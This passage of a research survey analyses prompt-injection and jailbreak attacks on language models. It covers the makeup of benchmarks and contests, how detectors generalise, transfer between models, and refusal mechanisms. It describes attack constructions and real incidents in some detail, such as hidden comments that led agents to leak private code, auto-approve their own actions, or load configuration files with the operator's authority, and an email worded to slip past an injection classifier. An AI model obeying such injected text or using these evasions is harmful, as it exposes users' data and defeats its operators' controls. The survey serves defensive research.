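| PIArena | 495 | 42 | 15 | 40 | 4 | 57 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| All curated | 4,663 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

Contestants disguised their text (obfuscation) in 69% of templates, compared with 5% for benchmark designers. They also imitated trusted markup about twice as often, and there was a similar gap in social engineering. Labelling errors explain little of these differences. When Damianakis and Psounis used human-labelled texts to correct the shares, obfuscation in the contest sample fell to 63% and social engineering to 59%, but no difference changed direction.

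The gap in obfuscation is the most convincing of the three, because no benchmark comes near the contest's share. The highest figure is 30%, in a set of only 20 templates. The benchmarks vary widely in the other two classes, so the curated average depends mainly on how many templates each one contributes. AgentDojo has more spoofing and more social engineering than the contest, while ASB has no social engineering.

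Suppose an input classifier catches 95% of undisguised attacks and 40% of obfuscated ones. On a test set with the curated share of obfuscation, its recall is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 92%. With the contest's share, its recall is about 57%. A developer who saw only the first figure would expect about eight attacks in 100 to get through, but a determined attacker could get about 43 through. Most benchmarks can also understate the value of a defence against fake markup, which is more common in the contest.

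Agent benchmarks are especially narrow. ASB, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn each contain more than a trace of only two to four classes, and none has a template with scenario framing. Six of the thirteen sources have no output coercion. Only two sources cover all six classes with injections, and together they have 174 templates. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks publish their class shares and include attacks from people who faced a live defence.

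Maple and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in jailbreak collections, where role-play templates and personas tend to crowd out less famous methods such as encoding. They worry about comparisons over time, because if a model resists more attacks than last year's model did, the cause could be better training or a different set of attacks. Scenario framing, which includes personas, is fairly rare in the injection benchmarks, so the two fields overrepresent different constructions.

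The reason the contest mix is so different is less clear. Damianakis and Psounis attribute it to attackers who could observe a defence and adapt to it, though they acknowledge that the finding rests on one competition. The contest also differed from the benchmarks in that every attack was an email, every entrant wanted the same tool call, and the two target models had different weaknesses. Direct instructions often worked on Phi-3, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini usually had to seem to fit the user's task. The leading teams often imitated the markers of a new user turn. The organisers did not remove these markers until the second phase, and the labelled sample covers only the first. The raw records include the defence that each entry faced, so a researcher could check whether obfuscation was more common against the text classifier than against spotlighting alone. That comparison would be better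 evidence of adaptation than the pooled shares.

The shares also describe what people tried, which may not be what worked. Damianakis and Psounis found that only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their objective. The labelled sample over-represents entries that triggered the email tool, but most of its entries still failed. One team could also have contributed a hundred templates with the same construction by editing a single attack a hundred times.

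### Finding families without labels

If attacks with the same construction form natural groups, an algorithm should be able to find those groups without labels. Damianakis and Psounis tested this on the curated templates using an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. Because an ordinary encoder places texts mainly by meaning, they ran one encoder twice, first as it was, then with an instruction to represent each text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic and task. The k-means algorithm then sorted the templates into 33 clusters, the number of techniques found in the curated set.

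They compared the clusters with the 631 combinations of classes and techniques in the labels, using *adjusted mutual information*:

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

Here, I measures how much information a template's cluster gives about its label, E is the value of I expected from random groupings of the same sizes, and M is the average of the information in the clusters and the information in the labels. The score is about 0 for chance groupings and 1 for a perfect match.

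The encoder's clusters matched the labels better with the instruction, scoring 0.51 rather than 0.36. A different encoder without the instruction scored 0.26. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40, because each benchmark reuses its own techniques.

But much of this success depends on ASB, whose five wrappers each repeat 400 times. On the other 2,663 templates, the instructed encoder scored 0.37, the ordinary encoder 0.33 and the grouping by benchmark 0.32. Without ASB, the instructed encoder's lead over the grouping by benchmark shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05.

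Comparing templates across benchmarks is even harder. Damianakis and Psounis made a simpler map with ten clusters and measured how often two templates landed in the same one. Within a benchmark, templates with identical sets of techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different sets. Across benchmarks, the rates were only 0.3% for identical sets and 1.3% for different sets. Two randomly chosen templates share a cluster 15% of the time, mostly because they often come from the same benchmark.

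The clusters therefore reflect how attacks are built within a benchmark, but across benchmarks they reflect differences in writing style. One cluster consists of plain commands with emphasis from ASB, and another is dominated by the same two techniques but comes from other benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this and consider a better encoder the remaining task. For now, an algorithm that compares attack texts by similarity could easily miss that two attacks are built the same way if different people wrote them. The labels may also group texts that a model handles quite differently. Clustering the texts can't show whether they do, because the encoder is not the model under attack.

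Abdelnabi and colleagues clustered the contest prompts too, to show how varied they are. They represented each prompt by its vocabulary, giving more weight to distinctive words. They used k-means to make 500 clusters, and the 20 largest contained between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each. They also used HDBSCAN, which forms clusters only where texts lie close together. It found 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts unassigned, equal to about 45% of the distinct prompts in the dataset.

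This large remainder is good evidence that the attacks vary in wording, but only weak evidence that they vary in construction. Two emails that both claim to come from the user's manager may share few distinctive words, so a method based on vocabulary will separate them. The class labels suggest much more repetition, since three classes besides instruction manipulation each appear in about two-thirds or more of the contest sample. Whoever runs k-means chooses the number of clusters, so the figure of 500 is not a finding.

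Abdelnabi and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 read successful attacks from the second phase in batches of ten and derive 12 families from them, including forged summaries, imitation of a tool's format and social pressure. Nobody has checked the families by hand or labelled the 208,095 prompts with them, so their frequencies are unknown.

### Construction and delivery in thirteen incidents

Benchmarks and contests largely fix in advance how an attack reaches the model, so they can make the construction of its text look more important than it is in practice. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products from 2024 to 2026, and classified construction separately from delivery. No attack needed more than three classes of construction. Instruction manipulation appeared in all thirteen attacks, structural spoofing in five, and obfuscation in one. Social engineering,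 scenario framing and output coercion appeared in two each. Documented variants add one more case each of spoofing and obfuscation.

In four incidents, the main version of the attack used instruction manipulation alone. One gave attackers a way to take over accounts through Perplexity's browser, Comet. Its text was an ordinary instruction to the agent, but it was hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit, where the agent would see it and a person would not. In another, a plain instruction in a source-code comment made GitHub Copilot switch on automatic approval of its own actions, after which the attacker could run code. A third used a sentence in full view on a web page, addressed to ChatGPT by name.

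How stolen data got out also depended on delivery. In CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, the instruction was in a comment that the site did not display to reviewers. The instruction was to answer with a series of images, one per character, and each image request sent that character of private code to the attacker. This counts as output coercion under PIAtlas, but the attack would have achieved little if the product had not loaded the images.

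Construction mattered more when an attack had to get past a control. The EchoLeak email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which let it pass Microsoft's injection classifier. The rest of the attack depended on delivery, because Copilot retrieved the email by itself and the data left through an approved image address. In "Comment and Control", a set of attacks on three coding agents, one text used a fake marker for trusted content and claimed that the environment was safe. The attack on Copilot bypassed three runtime defences, but its instruction was hidden in a comment, so construction may not be the main reason it worked.

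Obfuscation appears in 69% of the contest sample but in the main version of only one of the thirteen incidents. One plausible reason is that contestants could change little except the words. The organisers chose the channel, the tool and the defences, so an entrant whose email was caught had to rewrite it. Attackers outside a contest can look for a different channel or a less guarded product. The set of incidents is also small and skewed towards assistants with tools. Security researchers reported the incidents, and they have little reason to encode a command that already works in plain English.

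## Whether detectors recognise families they were not trained on

Public attack collections omit many constructions, so a detector trained on them will eventually encounter a family that was not in its training data. Whether it detects the new family depends on what it learned from the old ones, and the usual tests reveal little about that.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

Researchers usually test a detector by shuffling the labelled texts, training it on about 80% of them and measuring its recall on the rest. Most collections contain many variants of a few constructions, and shuffling puts variants of each one in both sets. The test therefore mostly measures recall on constructions the detector was trained on, even though none of the test texts appears in the training data.

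Agent Security Bench has 400 variants of each of its five wrappers. A random split puts about 320 variants of each wrapper in the training set and about 80 in the test set. A detector could catch every attack in the test set by memorising the fixed words of the five wrappers, without learning anything that helps it detect a sixth. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because each variant names a different tool.

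In a leave-one-family-out test, the researcher removes every payload in one family from the training data, trains the detector on the other families and measures recall on the missing one. The researcher then repeats this for each of the other families, training a new detector each time.

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a collection of 1,000 attack texts, with 200 in each of five families.

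| Family | Recall after a random split | Recall when the family is held out |
|---|---|---|
| Fake system messages | 96% | 90% |
| Claims of authority | 97% | 85% |
| Role-play stories | 95% | 80% |
| Encoded commands | 98% | 30% |
| Gibberish strings | 94% | 15% |
| Mean | 96% | 60% |

Based on the random split, we would estimate that one attack in 25 gets through, but the estimate from the held-out test is ten in 25. The mean detection rate of 60% in the held-out test could still be too optimistic, because new attacks may not be spread evenly over the five families. An attacker who can choose will favour the families the detector misses most, so the lowest figure in the column may matter more than the mean.

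How strict the test is depends on how families are defined. If a collection lists two kinds of encoding as separate families, holding out one leaves a closely similar family in the training data.

### Jailbreak probes on unfamiliar methods

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on probes. They applied 35 published jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and added the unaltered requests, which gave 10,800 prompts. Most of the methods are constructions, such as personas, encodings and demands about the form of the answer, though a few are named after the program that wrote the text. Five open models with roughly three to eight billion parameters answered every prompt, and another language model judged whether each answer carried out the request.

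For each model, Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict from the prompt alone whether the attempt would succeed. Each probe's input was the activations at the prompt's last token, averaged over all the model's layers. One kind of probe was linear, and the other two were small neural networks that can pick up more complicated patterns. To test the probes on known methods, they used a random split with equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would score 50%. They then held out the ten most successful methods, one at a time. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of probe.

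| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy on held-out methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Mean accuracy fell for every model, though the probes did well on some held-out methods and worse than guessing on others. Accuracy fell even though the test was lenient in two ways. The probes had been trained on all 300 requests in other wrappers. The collection also contains several closely related methods, such as four that use the same encoding, so the training data could still include a method very similar to the held-out one.

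Ministral is the exception. Kirch and colleagues point out that it had no explicit safety training, so there may be fewer separate obstacles for an attack to overcome. Another possible explanation is the amount of data. Ministral's balanced dataset was nearly six times as large as the one for Llama 3.2 because far more attempts succeeded against Ministral.

The scores below 50% are hard to interpret because the held-out sets are unlikely to have equal numbers of successes and failures. Most contain 300 attempts, apparently one for each request, and no method succeeded against Llama 3.2 more than 14% of the time. If the sets do contain every attempt, a probe that always predicted failure would have scored at least 86% on that model. The actual probes averaged 55–64%, so in that case they must have predicted success far too often. They may still have ranked the attempts usefully but set the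 threshold for predicting success too low, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features inside the model. Their experiment is good evidence against one simple feature that marks every successful jailbreak, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a shared feature that is harder to read. It also leaves open whether a probe could recognise jailbreaks as attacks even when they succeed for unrelated reasons. Every prompt in the study contained a harmful request, and the probes only had to separate the attempts that worked from those that failed.

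The features the probes found do influence the models, even though they did not carry over reliably from one method to the next. The models complied with an average of 21% of 100 plain harmful requests. Compliance fell to about 5% when the researchers shifted a model's activations towards what the best kind of probe associated with failure, and rose to 41% when they shifted them the other way.

### A near-perfect result on held-out tools

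A year later, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, reported almost no misses on held-out families. Their detector, AdvGuard, protects an application's system prompt from users who try to extract it through a series of questions. It works in three stages:

1. A small classifier examines each query by itself and blocks obvious attempts.
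2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided that the similarity exceeds a threshold. A user who keeps rewording the same question produces a growing cluster of linked queries.
3. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity, and a graph neural network, which classifies patterns of links, decides whether each one is an attack. It receives the strength and arrangement of the links but not the words.

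Nayan and colleagues trained the network on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been held out. Each time they used about 2,000 clusters, half of them harmless. Recall was 99.9% for one held-out family and 100% for the other three, with no false positives.

The contrast with the jailbreak probes comes largely from what counts as a family. AdvGuard's four families (PLeak, LeakAgent, PromptFuzz and the attack of Zhang and colleagues) are named after tools or authors rather than constructions. All four send long runs of related queries, which is the pattern the network detects. Holding out one family removes its wording from the training data but leaves many examples of that pattern.

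The common goal also helps AdvGuard keep linking the queries. All four try to extract the system prompt, so their queries stay close in meaning however much the wording changes. If an attacker used one construction for many unrelated requests, the queries would probably form a much looser cluster.

Finally, AdvGuard had an easier task than the jailbreak probes. It had to tell extraction attempts from harmless prompts, drawn largely from collections of maths problems, film reviews and general questions, while the probes had to tell one harmful prompt from another. Other tests by Nayan and colleagues suggest that the prepared clusters were easier than live traffic. When they mixed queries from the same four tools into streams of ordinary prompts, recall ranged from 91% to 100%. In a separate comparison on real conversations, the first stage alone caught only 69% of attacks, so the near-perfect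 figure is very little evidence of how AdvGuard performs on single texts. AdvGuard also ignores retrieved documents, and a CV with one hidden line would never form a cluster.

The two results are therefore compatible. A detector can recognise a new family if the family shares whatever the detector measures, and the four extraction tools shared it almost completely.

### A shared symptom in the model's uncertainty

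A detector can also cover unfamiliar families by looking for a side effect that many of them share. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks in which a program appends an optimised string to a harmful request. Early strings looked like gibberish, so a filter could catch them by checking how improbable the text was. Newer programs produce more fluent strings, which makes this filter less useful.

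The detector instead follows the model's *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that entropy tends to rise when an optimised string begins and then stays high. They take the median entropy over the system prompt as a baseline and express each later value as a distance Z from it, scaled by the typical variation. A running total W then accumulates these distances:

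W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + Z(t) − k)

Here t is the token's position, and k is an allowance, set to zero in the main tests. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 5 and the first four tokens give Z values of 0.5, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.2. W moves through 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, staying below the threshold. A single surprising word would not trigger the alarm, but if every token after that scores 1.2, W reaches 6.1 on the fifth of them and triggers it.

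The detector reached an F1 of 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.74 for the best filter that flags improbable text. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks. The test used 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, which the researchers selected so that overall improbability could not separate the two groups. Across six models, F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85.

The detector needs no training, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose h using examples of all five attack families, so this headline result does not come from a held-out test. Because h is a single number, the advantage is probably small. They also ran a leave-one-out analysis, with a more sensitive setting of k, and report the same qualitative trend. However, all five families are named after programs that search for strings, and each attack in this test put its string at the end of the user's message.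 Holding out one program therefore tests the detector only on another of the same kind, and gives no reason to expect the detector to flag a note in plain prose that claims to come from the user's manager.

### Injections that wait for a trigger

New constructions that appear after a detector's release also provide a natural held-out test. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injections that lie dormant until a later event, such as a particular remark from the user. They built 896 pairs, each containing a plain command and a conditional version of the same request, placed in the same document. The two versions therefore differ only in construction, except that the conditional one also acts later in the conversation.

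On average, the models carried out 2.4% of the plain commands and 16.5% of the conditional versions. One model trained against injections resisted every plain command but still carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones. In small trials on nine commercial agents, with 30 attempts on each, the conditional versions succeeded in 43–83% of attempts and the plain ones in at most 3%.

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three released injection classifiers, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and none caught more than 52.7% of the conditional injections at a 1% false-positive rate. They attribute this to missing training data rather than to any inherent difficulty in detecting such injections. Retraining partly supports this explanation. Attacks on live agents succeeded 34.3% of the time without a detector, about 8% with existing classifiers retrained on conditional examples, and 3.0% with DeFuse, a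 new detector.

But retraining turns an unseen family into a known one, and the sibling problem returns. The same generator produced both DeFuse's training attacks and the 896 pairs. It can produce nearly 800,000 distinct texts, all built from 32 sentence patterns, ten linking words, 24 triggers and 104 requests. DeFuse's harmless training examples were real office emails, so it may also have learned to tell real emails from generated text. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe DeFuse as a detector of surface form that has not been hardened against an adaptive attacker. Although the 3.0% is a fair measure of how well DeFuse handles this generator's attacks, it is a poor guide to how well it would handle conditional injections from other sources.

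### Many requests in one construction

A large test set can still contain few distinct requests or few distinct constructions. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) separated requests from constructions in a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state. One of the study's twelve attack families, SAA, puts a fixed template and an optimised suffix around a request. The published SAA texts have different suffixes but all make the same request, so a detector's result on them might depend on that request. The researchers therefore built SAA-850, which uses the SAA construction with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests with the suffix removed.

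The table shows the share of prompts that one detector, MTK, caught with a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, and flags unusual patterns.

| Model | SAA, one request | SAA-850, many requests | SAA-850 without the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
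| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

Changing the request made almost no difference on any model. Removing the suffix made a very large difference on the two Llama models, so the construction probably caused the misses there. This is some of the clearest evidence that a detector can fail on a whole family, whatever the attacker asks for. The same pattern did not appear on Vicuna, where MTK missed most of the requests even without the suffix, or on Mistral, where it caught nearly everything. The Mistral result depended on a favourable draw of reference prompts and other random choices, and the median detection rate for SAA over 50 draws was 30.3%.

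The reference prompts came from general lists of harmful requests, so all twelve families were new to MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues then made SAA a known family by replacing 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA-like ones. On Llama 3, the detection rate for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the SAA rate from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Anyone who adds examples of a missed family to the reference prompts therefore has to retest all the other families.

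### Fixing the false-positive rate

AUROC, a popular summary of detector quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but an application has to set one to block anything. *Beyond AUROC* reports that on Llama 2, MTK had a high AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but caught only 11.4% of the attacks. Most of the attacks scored above the great majority of harmless prompts but just below the threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, MTK caught them all.

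The internal detectors catch far fewer attacks when fewer false positives are allowed. On Llama 2, the four detectors caught an average of 49–71% of attacks across the twelve families with about 5% false positives, but 8–36% with about 1%. At the 1% level, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% on any of the four models.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the harmless prompts used to set its threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold with a curated set of instructions, the intended 5% rate became 12–27% on prompts from real users. Resetting the threshold with real users' prompts roughly restored the intended rate, but average detection on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

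The other studies' headline figures rest on very different false-positive rates.

| Result | Headline figure | False positives behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak probes of Kirch and colleagues, known methods | 70–89% accuracy | 12–28% of failed attempts, with no harmless requests in the test |
| AdvGuard, held-out tools | 99.98% mean recall | None in about 1,000 harmless clusters per test |
| Entropy detector on LLaMA-2-7B | F1 of 0.82 | About 22% |
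| Released classifiers on conditional injections | At most 52.7% recall | 1% |
| DeFuse on conditional injections | 3.0% attack success | 5% |

The probes' rates come from their published counts of right and wrong predictions. These rates are high even for familiar methods. The data include no harmless requests, so nobody can work out what the probes would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

About 80% of the prompts the entropy detector flagged were attacks, and its F1 was 0.82. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, these published figures imply that it caught about 84% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic might trigger fewer false alarms. But a developer who could accept only a 1% false-positive rate on prompts like these would have to raise the threshold a long way, and the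 detector would then miss many of the attacks it had caught.

AdvGuard's recall would hardly change as long as its false-positive rate stays near zero. Finding no false alarms in 1,000 harmless clusters is still compatible with an actual false-positive rate of about 0.3%, and AdvGuard wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless queries in one set of real conversations. For conditional injections, the false-positive limit was 1% for the old classifiers and 5% for DeFuse, so DeFuse's apparent lead may come partly from the looser limit.

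## How success carries over between variants, models and applications

An attack text that works once may fail after rewording, against another model or in another application. Researchers use the term "transfer" for success in any of these new conditions, but each kind of transfer needs its own test. A test isolates the effect of one change only if everything else stays the same.

| Transfer to | What changes | What stays the same |
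|---|---|---|
| A variant | The wording | Construction, request, delivery, model and application |
| Another model | The model | The attack text and the application |
| Another application | The system prompt, the tools, the user's task or the platform | The attack text and the model |

When researchers test an attack on a different application, they often have to change the request too. For example, an attack that tells an email assistant to send a message needs a new request before it can work on an agent that only manages a calendar.

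### Rewording an attack

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked AI agents that review code on GitHub. An outsider proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which contains the changed files and a written description. In the workflows the researchers studied, opening a pull request starts the reviewing agent without human approval. They ran every attack on real, temporary projects of their own, because simulated tools can behave differently from live ones.

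An attacker can put the attack text in a pull request's description, which the agent receives as ordinary user-level content. The attacker can also add a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which project owners normally use to explain their conventions to an agent. The agent's software loads that file with the operator's authority, even though no owner has accepted the pull request.

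Isbarov and colleagues used two attacks for the rewording test. One tried to make the agent overlook a security flaw in the submitted code, and the other tried to make it publish an access token. For each attack and each channel, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases that kept the goal but changed the phrasing, the order of sections and the harmless text around the instruction. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 then processed each paraphrase once. For both attacks, all ten paraphrases in the configuration file succeeded and all ten in the description failed.

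The outcome changed every time the text was moved to the other channel and never when it was only reworded, which suggests that success depended on the channel. A forged system message has to imitate authority, but a configuration file already has it, so its wording matters less. A test on three Gemini models showed the same effect. An instruction to reveal an API key failed in all five runs on each model when it was in the description, and succeeded in all five when it was in the configuration file.

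The paraphrase check is small, covering one workflow, one model and two attacks, with a single run per paraphrase. Using the 95% interval that the paper applies to its other results, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and ten failures with a rate as high as 28%. The failures also provide little evidence about how fragile a working attack is, because the original texts had already failed when delivered through the description. The test could show only whether rewording would make them work. Measuring fragility would require paraphrasing an attack that succeeds through a channel where wording matters.

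On some models, the delivery channel did not determine whether an attack succeeded. The next table shows how many attacks succeeded through each channel. Each attack had the same result in all five runs.

| Model | From a pull request description or issue | From a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
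| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration files that defeated older models from the same companies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to establish a trend. The table also leaves out an attack that only runs up the project owner's bill by keeping the agent busy. This attack worked from the description on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, perhaps because it involves more of the agent's normal work.

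### Predicting transfer between models

Attackers often develop a jailbreak on an open model they can run themselves, then try it on a closed one. This sometimes works, but researchers have had no reliable way to predict when. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests two possible predictors: how strongly the jailbreak works on the first model (the source), and how similarly the source and the second model (the target) represent text.

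To measure strength, they sampled ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and had a language-model judge score each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). Strength is the mean of the ten scores and success is the highest:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the prompt has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. The prompt is weak, but an attacker who keeps trying could still get what he wants. The distinction matters because, for nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 on the same model. A researcher who samples only one answer can easily record a failure for a prompt that works on the next try.

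To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt in each model, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, its neighbours. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs they share, divided by the number found in either. If the models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50 / (100 + 100 − 50), or 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't simply record whether two models refuse the same requests.

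The experiment covered 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. For every pair of models, Angell and colleagues treated one as the source and the other as the target, and calculated an AUROC, the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails on the target. They counted a jailbreak as successful if its success score was at least 0.5, and averaged the AUROC over both directions.

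In this sample, no pair of models with highly similar representations had a low AUROC, so within these pairs, strength on one model predicted success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, perhaps partly because some requests are mild enough for almost any model to answer. The relation between similarity and AUROC looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large, and three of those are successive versions of Llama 70B.

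AUROC can also be high when few jailbreaks transfer, because it measures how well an attacker could choose attacks by their strength on the source. For example, if a target resists 99% of the prompts and the 1% that succeed are the strongest ones on the source, the AUROC is close to 1.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate other models' answers to harmless prompts. In one pair this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, the prompts that were strong on the imitator after training succeeded more often on the imitated model than those that had been strong before. The prompts and the imitated model were unchanged, so imitation had made the imitator's weaknesses a better predictor of the other model's. New attacks tuned on the imitators also transferred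 better than attacks tuned on the original models.

This is good evidence that resemblance helps an attacker, though it comes from three pairs of models and one kind of newly tuned attack. Angell and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks exploit a basic flaw in how models represent text, beyond the failure of safety training to cover unusual inputs. Their results don't settle that, because two models that represent text similarly could also have similar gaps in their safety training, and an attack that exploits such a gap would transfer just as well.

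### One internal weakness or several

If all jailbreaks worked through the same internal mechanism, success would depend less on the payload family than on how strongly the text affected that mechanism. Work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 gave some support to this idea. They averaged a model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get what they called a *refusal direction*. Removing this direction from the activations made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

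The same year, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky studied jailbreak vectors, which describe how a jailbreak shifts a model's activations relative to the plain request. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) groups both projects with work that explains jailbreaks by one general effect, a weaker internal signal that the request is harmful.

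Later researchers found that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate inside a model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's request and the refusal signal at a template token just after it, and compared three jailbreak methods that use different constructions. The table gives the results for successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B.

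| Method | Construction | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | The model plays a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | A program rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | The request appears as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern. The result counts against a weaker harmfulness signal as the single mechanism, because DAN succeeded while that signal was active. Weaker refusal can't be the whole explanation either, because the model complied with PAIR prompts even though they activated the refusal direction. That fits poorly with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model processes the prompt. Some other part of the model's state must also affect whether it refuses.

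Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal appeared while the model was writing its answer, even if it had been missing before. By then the model had usually committed to answering. They therefore trained models so that harmful content activates both signals together, before and during the answer. This cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One defence may therefore work against attacks that use different internal routes. But the training also included example refusals, so the overall reduction doesn't show how much linking the signals helped.

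Kumar and Ahuja argue that the same jailbreak method may succeed for different reasons on different requests, and that researchers should explain each jailbreak separately. Their program, LOCA, starts with a successful jailbreak and the plain request that the model refused, and looks for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that bring the refusal back. On Llama 3.1 8B it needed about six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed to do so even after 20.

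For one jailbreak that told the model it was in a "Developer Mode", LOCA needed only two changes in a middle layer to restore refusal. It strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless programming questions. The model may have processed the request partly as a coding task, although Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that such features are hard to interpret. They also counted a refusal as restored when the first token of the answer matched that of a refusal, which is a rough test. Short explanations for individual jailbreaks show that the method works, but showing that jailbreaks succeed for different reasons would require comparing many of them.

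Several mechanisms are compatible with the findings on model similarity. Two models that represent text alike could share many separate weaknesses, and an attack on any of them would tend to transfer from one model to the other. This would not imply that a model vulnerable to one family is also vulnerable to another. A model that complies with a persona attack might still refuse a request disguised as code, just as the probes of Kirch and colleagues detected some jailbreak methods and missed others. Chua and colleagues tested only one published method for each mechanism, so the table can't be used to determine whether all persona attacks behave like DAN.

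### Replaying contest emails

The largest replay of human-written injections used emails from the contest LLMail-Inject. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested entrants' emails on the same email assistant, running it with four models that had not been targets in the contest. The table compares the results with rates on earlier benchmarks.

| Model | Success of contest emails | Success on earlier benchmarks |
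|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 20% on AgentDojo, 22% on WASP |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | Not given |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% | Under 5% on AgentDojo and SEP |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% | At most 0.2% on agent benchmarks |

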